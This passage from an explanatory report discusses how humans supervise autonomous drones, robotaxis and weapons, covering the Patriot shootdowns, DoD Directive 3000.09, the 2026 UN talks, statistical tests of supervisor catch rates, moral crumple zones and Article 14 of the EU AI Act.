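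The battery limits how long he can take. Suppose the drone has 125 watt-hours left above its reserve. It uses 0.3 watt-hours per second while hovering and 0.25 in forward flight at 12.5 metres per second. The flight back to base takes 320 seconds and uses 80 watt-hours. That leaves 45 watt-hours, enough to hover over the clinic for 150 seconds.

The supervisor has less time if the drone is to land at the field. Flying there takes 12 watt-hours, and returning to base from there takes 92. That leaves 21 watt-hours, or 70 seconds of hovering, to share between the two decisions. If the supervisor spends 50 seconds on the first, he has 20 for the second. After 70 seconds the option of flying to the field should disappear from the screen, although the drone can wait over the clinic for another 80 seconds in case the van leaves. A single countdown to the return flight would not show this earlier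 deadline.

A headwind of 4 metres per second on the way home would cut the waiting time over the clinic from 150 seconds to about 25 and rule out the field. The software therefore has to keep recalculating the deadlines and should show the supervisor the current ones.

If nobody answers, the drone returns to base, a response the supervisor approved before take-off. If the link fails, the drone can hover briefly in case the link recovers, then return to base. The Global Hawk, a large US Air Force drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield when it loses contact with its operators, according to Technology and Society.

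A failing battery may make both holding and returning impossible, so the operator should approve emergency sites before the flight. The operator should also state when each site is usable, because a playing field that is suitable at night could be full of children at noon.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

A weapon cannot always hold or return, and it may kill the wrong people if its target is wrong. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where. These are the things an approval is supposed to cover. The laws of war also require an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, and the attacker must make these judgements again when the target changes.

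Some weapons let a person change their target after launch. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested how many Tomahawk missiles one person could redirect. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the participants reassigned them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures, and their situation awareness fell.

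The limit for this task is therefore between 12 and 16 missiles. This is broadly consistent with earlier simulations, in which one operator could control between 1 and 12 unmanned aircraft, according to *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. But the number depends on how often targets change. Cummings and Guerlain also found that performance fell once people were busy more than about 70% of the time, a threshold that is easier to apply to other tasks. If each missile needed a decision every 15 minutes and each decision took 45 seconds, 12 missiles would keep a person busy 60% of the time and 16 would keep them busy 80% of the time.

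The experiment tested whether people could manage the reassignments, not whether they could tell a military truck from a civilian one. A person who also has to make that judgement will need longer for each decision and can supervise fewer missiles.

Some weapons carry a camera that transmits pictures until impact, so a pilot who realises that the target is wrong can still redirect them. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, doubts that this amounts to meaningful control, because the pilot has to absorb a lot of information in very little time. A designer could make the decision easier by letting the pilot press one button to divert the weapon to an empty area chosen before launch. Steering it to a new target should require the full comparison and consent.

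### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects incoming aircraft and missiles, classifies them and fires interceptors at them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

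The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have made them doubt the classification. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust its software.

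A check for changes of target would not have saved the Tornado. The crew had authority to fire at missiles that threatened them, and the software had classified the Tornado as one. When a person authorises a category instead of a particular object, a wrong classification can bring a new target under the existing authorisation without any visible change. The crew needed evidence that did not come from the same software, such as a list of friendly flights or a connection to a headquarters that knew where those aircraft were.

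The problem extends beyond the Patriot. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied four that had been involved in shooting down civilian or friendly military aircraft. As the machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with few but very difficult tasks. Bode and Watts argue that an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, to understand the situation, and to be able to question the machine's choice. Training is necessary but does not guarantee any of this. In the Tornado case, better-trained operators would still have lacked the picture of the airspace.

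### Directive 3000.09

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets out US military policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and making sure that its use complies with the law of war. It does not require somebody to control the weapon by hand or approve every strike.

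The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself after someone activates it. If an operator can monitor it and halt an attack, the directive classes it as operator-supervised.

Weapons must complete their attacks within a time frame, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If a weapon cannot, it must end the attack or get further operator input before continuing. The rule for the delivery drone is similar, but a drone that needs approval for each site must get new approval whenever it chooses another one. An autonomous weapon that destroys one vehicle and turns to another within the same area and time frame may still be within its limits.

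The 2012 version was stricter about semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon was allowed to attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

Covered systems also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in urgent cases. A weapon whose software changes, for example through machine learning, must be tested again. The department revised the directive in January 2023, and that version was still in force in spring 2026. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver.

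### Five levels of control

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, sorts control over weapons into five levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of these levels in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* to propose rules that vary with the situation.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's judgement | When Amoroso and Tamburrini might allow it |
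|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate | By default |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | For known, mapped targets, or in structured situations where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present |
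| 4 | A program selects the target and attacks unless a person vetoes | Unacceptable | To defend sites or vehicles with people in them |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Unacceptable | Never |

Sharkey objects to level 3 because people tend to accept a computer's answer and neglect evidence against it. Olson and Sarter's airline pilots showed the same tendency when they approved flawed plans. Sharkey considers a short veto period worse because it makes no allowance for doubt. Under the laws of war, an attacker who is unsure whether somebody is a civilian must presume that they are, but a supervisor who is still unsure when the veto period ends has in effect permitted the attack.

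Extending the window from 10 seconds to a minute would not remove this objection. The supervisor could resolve more doubts, but the system would still attack if any remained.

Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that people should normally choose the targets, but they think a single rule for every weapon would be either too loose or too strict. Their exceptions depend on what the weapon is for, where it is used and how it behaves. They say systems that shoot down incoming rockets, such as the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, could operate at level 4. A weapon that waits over an area for targets, learns, or operates in a swarm is less predictable and would need stricter control. All exceptions would need international agreement.

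The best argument for exempting defensive weapons, as they propose, is speed. Cummings notes that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act, and rockets may leave little more time than that to decide. But the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was also defending an occupied site. The exception would be safer if it applied only where there were no friendly or civilian aircraft, or where the operators had an independent way to identify them.

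### Whether earlier limits can replace a later decision

Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a person can control a weapon even if nobody can guide or override it once it is deployed. The deployer controls it by restricting in advance where and when it operates and what it may attack. Wood considers a requirement to supervise the weapon during the attack to be a disguised ban on fully autonomous weapons.

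Wood compares the weapon to a smart thermostat that keeps his office at a temperature comfortable for him. Suppose he can set it only in the morning, and a colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous visits later. Because Wood is wearing a thick sweater, the thermostat lowers the temperature. He says the thermostat is still under his control, and the mistake is his for not thinking of the visitor. He calls such systems "will-extending", as opposed to "will-offloading", because they carry out what the person wants. His argument assumes that armies and manufacturers act in good faith.

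The example shows who is responsible, but the colleague may still become ill. Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to prevent unlawful attacks as well as to identify who is accountable, and they want a human to make decisions about life. They also object that advance planning helps little with targets of opportunity, which nobody knew about when the plan was made.

Limiting how long a weapon operates can improve safety more than some critics acknowledge. In a hypothetical example, a weapon searches an area for enemy trucks, two civilian trucks drive through each hour, and the software mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for enemy ones. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one attack on a civilian truck over 24 hours is about 38%. Requiring a supervisor to approve each attack would reduce that chance to about 5%, assuming the supervisor caught 90% of the mistakes. Limiting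 the weapon to half an hour would reduce it to 1% without a supervisor, and doing both would reduce it to 0.1%.

The half-hour limit works because few unexpected things can happen in that time, but it doesn't help when one does. If soldiers in an enemy truck stop and surrender, the time, the area and the type of vehicle all still match the authorisation, but an attack has become unlawful. Limits set beforehand can replace a later decision only where an event that could change the decision is unlikely to happen unnoticed, as with an incoming missile over empty sea. In a town, someone has to check the situation again before the attack.

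### Whether people identify targets better than machines

Cummings would require certification instead of human control, and her case depends on whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. She considers machines far better than pilots against buildings, bridges and other fixed targets that have been mapped. A Tomahawk missile can strike such a target from more than 1,000 miles away, to within about a metre, and if it hits the wrong building, someone chose or entered the wrong target. She thinks the most meaningful human decision comes when officials approve the target, often days or weeks before the attack.

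In 2019 she still preferred human judgement for moving or unexpected targets, because image-recognition software failed unpredictably. It could misidentify a school bus or fire engine seen from an unusual angle, and vehicles on a battlefield often lie at such angles. Software has improved since then, but that doesn't show how well a particular weapon recognises targets that an enemy is trying to disguise.

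People make serious mistakes too. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters as Iraqi and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

Cummings therefore proposes two separate certifications. People would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The weapon would be certified only if rigorous tests showed that it identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks armies would have a duty to use any weapon that passed. She would also end American arms manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. But she accepts that engineers do not yet know how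 to test such software for every kind of error, so her proposal would for now rule out using autonomous weapons against most moving targets.

Sharkey and the campaigners would probably not accept a better-than-human score as sufficient. One objection that Amoroso and Tamburrini describe is that leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine violates human dignity, and no accuracy test can resolve it. The other objections, that machines cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants and that nobody may be responsible for a mistake, depend on how well the machines perform and how the law assigns blame.

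Comparing people with machines also leaves out the arrangement most designers face, in which a person checks a machine. The Patriot's software was wrong, and the crew relied on it. In the Black Hawk case, the people who fired lacked information that someone else had. A certification test should therefore measure the operator and the weapon together, with the displays and time the operator would have in combat.

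### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so any party can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026 the treaty's group of governmental experts agreed on elements for a possible international instrument. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that together can identify, select and engage a target and cause loss of life without intervention by an operator. In a working paper that August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the draft definition workable and warned against weakening it.

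An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated combination". The legal scholar Aurel Sari considers the new wording looser in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In a military network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third device attack it, and their roles can change with the circumstances. It may then be impossible to know in advance which devices make up the weapon. A record of what a person authorised would have to be passed along with the target through the whole network.

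The experts also affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But at the insistence of countries including Russia and the United States, they removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Traceability matters when a weapon changes its target, because investigators may need to find out who authorised which target and when the weapon departed from it.

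Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that the treaty's review conference in November start negotiations on rules. By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding agreement, 70 of them parties to the treaty. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker compromise. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to work on a possible accord for two more years but did not commit to binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

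Under the new mandate, the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution a month earlier in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Until the parties agree, the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and each country decides for itself whether a weapon needs human approval before it attacks a new target.

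## Testing whether human supervision works

Governments decide whether a weapon needs a person's approval before it attacks, but engineers can measure whether that approval prevents mistakes. They can do the same for a robotaxi's remote assistant or a delivery robot's supervisor. They must compare the supervised machine with the same machine running alone, because a supervisor can make things worse by blocking sound actions or approving dangerous ones.

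### A test procedure

Before the test, the designer should write down which faults supervisors have to catch, the right response to each, and the latest moment that response would still work. The list should include faults the machine reports and faults it doesn't, such as overlooking a motorcyclist. It should also include failures of the supervision itself, such as a frozen camera image or a lost link. The participants should be the people who will do the job, working at their usual console with their usual number of machines.

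Testers should inject the faults without warning and late in a shift of realistic length. If a fault appears every ten minutes, the test measures how people respond when they expect trouble. Testers should use a simulator for dangerous faults. A company with remote assistants can also slip recorded requests with known answers into the ordinary queue, as long as the assistants' answers do not reach a real car.

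Testers should record four things:

| Measure | What counts | Example with a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed intervention | A harmful action goes ahead because the supervisor did nothing or acted too late | The robot rolls in front of a van |
| Wrong veto | The supervisor blocks a sound action | The supervisor stops the robot at an empty crossing |
| Wrong approval | The supervisor approves a harmful action | The supervisor presses "Cross now" as a car comes round the bend |
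| Time to effect | The time from the first sign of trouble until the machine is safe | The robot stands still 7 seconds after the van appears |

If the van arrives after 6 seconds, the intervention in the last row has failed, even if the supervisor pressed the button after 4.

An average score can hide a dangerous weakness. If nine supervisors catch every fault and a tenth catches none, the average is still 90%. O'Hara and Higgins pass on advice to judge tests of nuclear control rooms by the lowest scores as well as the average. They also warn that a good result does not show how people achieved it. A crew that succeeds while barely understanding the situation may fail next time.

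Endsley's (1988) Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests that understanding. Testers freeze the simulation at random moments and immediately question the supervisor about the situation. The random timing prevents supervisors from preparing, and the immediate questions avoid a problem with later interviews, in which people forget details or reconstruct events too neatly. For the delivery robot, testers could hide the screen and ask where the nearest car is (perception), whether the robot has time to cross (comprehension) and what it will do if nobody answers (projection).

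*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which draws on fourteen earlier reviews, suggests SAGAT as the best current practice, although users find it awkward. Awareness and performance are only moderately related, so a good SAGAT score cannot replace the fault test. Testers should also run SAGAT and the fault test in separate sessions, because a SAGAT freeze wakes up a bored supervisor and could improve the response to the next fault.

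### What a veto is worth

Suppose a machine proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the supervisor blocks 60% of the harmful ones and 1% of the others. The supervisor then blocks 60 harmful actions and 999 harmless ones, so about 17 in every 18 vetoes are mistakes. The veto is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful action outweighs about 17 wrong blocks.

More generally, let *q* be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the supervisor stops, and *b* the share of sound actions that the supervisor blocks. The veto pays if

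**value of a prevented harm ÷ cost of a wrong block > (1 − q) × b ÷ (q × s)**

The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Harmful actions stopped | Sound actions blocked | Wrong blocks per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 999 | 17 |
| Supervisor stops 90% of harmful actions | 90 | 999 | 11 |
| Supervisor blocks only 0.1% of sound actions | 60 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Machine proposes only 10 harmful actions | 6 | 1,000 | 167 |

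The veto may not pay if a wrong block could itself cost a life, for example by grounding a drone that carries a defibrillator.

A company should repeat the calculation when its software improves, as the last row shows. The supervisor is as skilled as before, but now blocks 167 sound actions for each harmful one. The real ratio may be worse, because people tend to miss more faults when faults are rarer. One remedy is to show the supervisor only the proposals most likely to be wrong, if the software can pick them out.

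### When approval releases a stopped machine

The calculation assumes that the machine would have acted anyway, so a supervisor who misses a fault makes the outcome no worse. That assumption doesn't hold for a machine that stops and waits for consent. In Austin, the robotaxi had already stopped for the school bus, and it drove on because the remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

Suppose stopped cars send 10,000 requests to proceed, and proceeding would be dangerous in 100 of these cases. The agent correctly approves 99% of the 9,900 safe requests (9,801) and wrongly approves 5% of the 100 dangerous ones (5). If the cars would have been safe where they were, the agent's approvals created all five dangers. The arrangement then does more good than harm only if a dangerous approval is less than about 1,960 times as bad as a needless wait (9,801 ÷ 5).

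If two agents have to agree before a car moves, and their mistakes are independent, the expected number of dangerous releases falls from 5 to 0.25. The number of correctly released cars falls only to about 9,703. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same blurred image are likely to make the same mistake.

When a machine waits for human approval before acting, a test should report wrong approvals separately from missed interventions. A company that combines the two could overlook the danger its supervisors create by wrongly approving actions when the machine would otherwise have waited.

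### How many faults to inject

A few successes prove little. If supervisors really catch 90% of faults, the chance that they catch *n* in a row is 0.9ⁿ. This drops below 5% at *n* = 29, so testers need 29 successes without a failure to claim a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The general rule is

**n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(catch rate to be shown)**

For a catch rate of 99%, the number of faults needed rises to 299. Testers who want to allow one miss need 46 faults for the 90% claim and 473 for the 99% claim. They must decide whether to allow a miss before they start.

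Such a test also fails many good supervisors. A group that catches 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. A company may then be tempted to repeat the test until it passes. If its supervisors catch 90% of faults, ten attempts give it a 38% chance of passing at least once, so it should have to report every attempt.

The formula also assumes that the faults are independent. Twenty-nine faults given to one person are weaker evidence than one fault given to each of 29 people, because that one person learns to expect faults and may be unusually good or bad at the task.

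Realistic tests take a long time. In the veto example, one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, so a supervisor who handles 500 proposals a shift would see a harmful one every second shift. At that rate, a test with 29 faults takes 58 shifts, and one with 299 takes 598. The 58 shifts would also include about 29,000 sound proposals, enough to measure the rate of wrong vetoes well. If faults are much rarer, testers have to inject them more often than they really occur, and the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

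### Oversight that excuses a faulty system

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 such policies and concludes that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, but that the policies still make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can point to the human check instead of fixing the software, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for harm the software causes.

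The first problem affects experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

The veto example shows how the second problem could arise with a machine. A supervisor who catches 60% of harmful actions lets 40 out of 100 through. If the company relies on the supervisor to justify releasing worse software, which proposes 250 harmful actions instead of 100, then 100 get through. That is as many as the better software would have caused with no supervisor.

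One reply is that Green studied government decisions, where mistakes can take months to be discovered, while the supervisor of a vehicle often sees the result within seconds. Some supervisors do intervene well, such as the 737 MAX crew that switched off MCAS the day before the first crash. Workload also matters, and an employer can change it. Green himself notes, in Hindi (2025), *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

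These replies weaken Green's claim that people cannot supervise algorithms effectively, but not his objection to assuming that they can. He proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight works, and the public would review the justification and the evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Similarly, a robotaxi company would have to give a regulator its test results before it removed the safety driver.

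### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Newspapers still blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident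 would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but she objects to considering their actions separately from the plant's design and management.

Certification can produce the same result. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Nobody has certified that pilots can take over in that time, but if one fails to, the autopilot has still met its standard and the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

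Elish does not think the operator is blamed after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The harm had come to light slowly, investigators had already found the software error, and the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong.

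Sometimes the operator deserves part of the blame. The operator in Tempe was watching television, and excusing everyone in her position would remove a reason to pay attention. Testing trained colleagues under the same conditions can help divide the blame. If most of them miss the same fault, the design is to blame, but if nearly all of them catch it, the individual bears more of the responsibility.

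The law can also put more of the cost on the manufacturer. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports an argument that a system that is hard to oversee could count as a defective product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), these rules require companies to disclose evidence and let courts presume a defect in some cases, such as when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. Liability would not prevent the accident, but it would make relying on a supervisor who cannot do the job less profitable.

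Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives" for military systems that act too fast or too slowly for people to follow. They are modelled on the documents in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide. Commanders would authorise what a system may do in advance, when they have time to think, after studying it in a simulation that slows down fast decisions and speeds up slow ones. Like the advance limits that Wood defends, a directive cannot cover events that nobody foresaw. Devitt presents the directives as a method to develop and leaves the specific legal and ethical limits open.

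### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates them:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of it, and its behaviour and effects can be traced back to that understanding.

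Neither condition requires a person to operate the controls, so a driverless car could meet both. A car that has a driver might still fail both if the driver is confused.

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) lists several kinds of reasons a system should track: moral reasons such as respecting regulations, strategic ones such as getting home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. Philosophers also distinguish proximal reasons, held by people close to the operation, from distal ones, such as society's reasons for having a traffic law. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can follow proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to follow distal ones. The car in Austin followed the agent's answer but not the reason for stopping at school buses, which is to protect children.

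Tracing exposes a different failure. The pilots in the first 737 MAX crash did not know that MCAS existed, so responsibility for what it did has to be traced to people at Boeing who knew about it, rather than to the pilots' understanding.

Researchers have started to turn these conditions into measurements. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes an earlier method that scores tracing by how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated car can exert. In his own framework, he maps everyone with influence over a system, from the user to the regulator, and assesses whether they have the knowledge and ability to use that influence. He finds tracking harder to measure because someone first has to define whose reasons count and check them for the particular system.

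In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions from the driver's point of view. Twenty-four people in a driving simulator overtook slower traffic on a country road at 50 km/h. In every automated run, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to prevent the collision. In one version, the driver and the car steered together, each sensing the other's force through the wheel. In the other, the car gave up the steering whenever the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. After each run, the drivers rated how far they felt in control, responsible and understood by the car.

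Drivers reacted faster when they and the car steered together. The more their steering conflicted with the car's, the less they felt it understood them. But drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Confident drivers may have chosen to wait, or some may have misjudged how well they were doing. Either way, asking people how much control they feel cannot replace measuring whether they intervene in time.

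The experiment cannot show how drivers would handle a rare fault. Each of the eight automated runs lasted less than two minutes and included a fault, and the instructions warned drivers that the automation might cause a collision. The participants were also young and came from one university's community. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method and do not claim that they apply to drivers in general.

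### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* summarises it, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

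The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The paper also describes a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, meant to turn the requirement into technical detail. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so having a person present is not enough. It adds that effectiveness is hard to define without agreement on what is safe enough. The Act sets no minimum catch rate, and a provider that wants to show its overseers are effective will need something like the tests described above.

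An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains. The date for AI built into products covered by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

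Most vehicles fall outside both groups. The Act lists cars, civil aircraft and drones in Section B of Annex I, and Article 14 does not apply directly to those products. Instead, the European Commission must consider the Act's requirements when it writes new rules under the laws for approving those vehicles. A robotaxi company therefore does not have to comply with Article 14 itself in August 2028. An AI system used for road safety in a traffic control centre may have to comply in December 2027, because Annex III covers safety components in traffic management. Delivery robots and other machinery will get equivalent requirements through the Machinery Regulation. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

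### An acceptance checklist

A designer or regulator should accept the supervision only if all of these statements are true:

1. Even a slow response, including the delay in the link and the time the machine takes to stop, fits within the time budget.
2. The test used the real job's supervisors, console and workload, with unannounced faults late in the shift.
3. The number of faults supports the claimed catch rate, and the company has reported every attempt at the test.
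4. The weakest supervisor and the hardest type of fault both met the minimum score.
5. The supervised machine did less harm than the same machine alone, counting wrong vetoes and wrong approvals.
6. Testers cut the link, cut the power and left requests unanswered, and the machine reached a safe state each time.
7. Supervisors have practised on cases in which the machine is wrong, and a mistaken veto does not count against them at work.
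8. A named person at the company understands the system's limits and has the authority to stop the whole fleet.
9. The company will repeat the test whenever it changes the software, the screen or the number of machines per supervisor.
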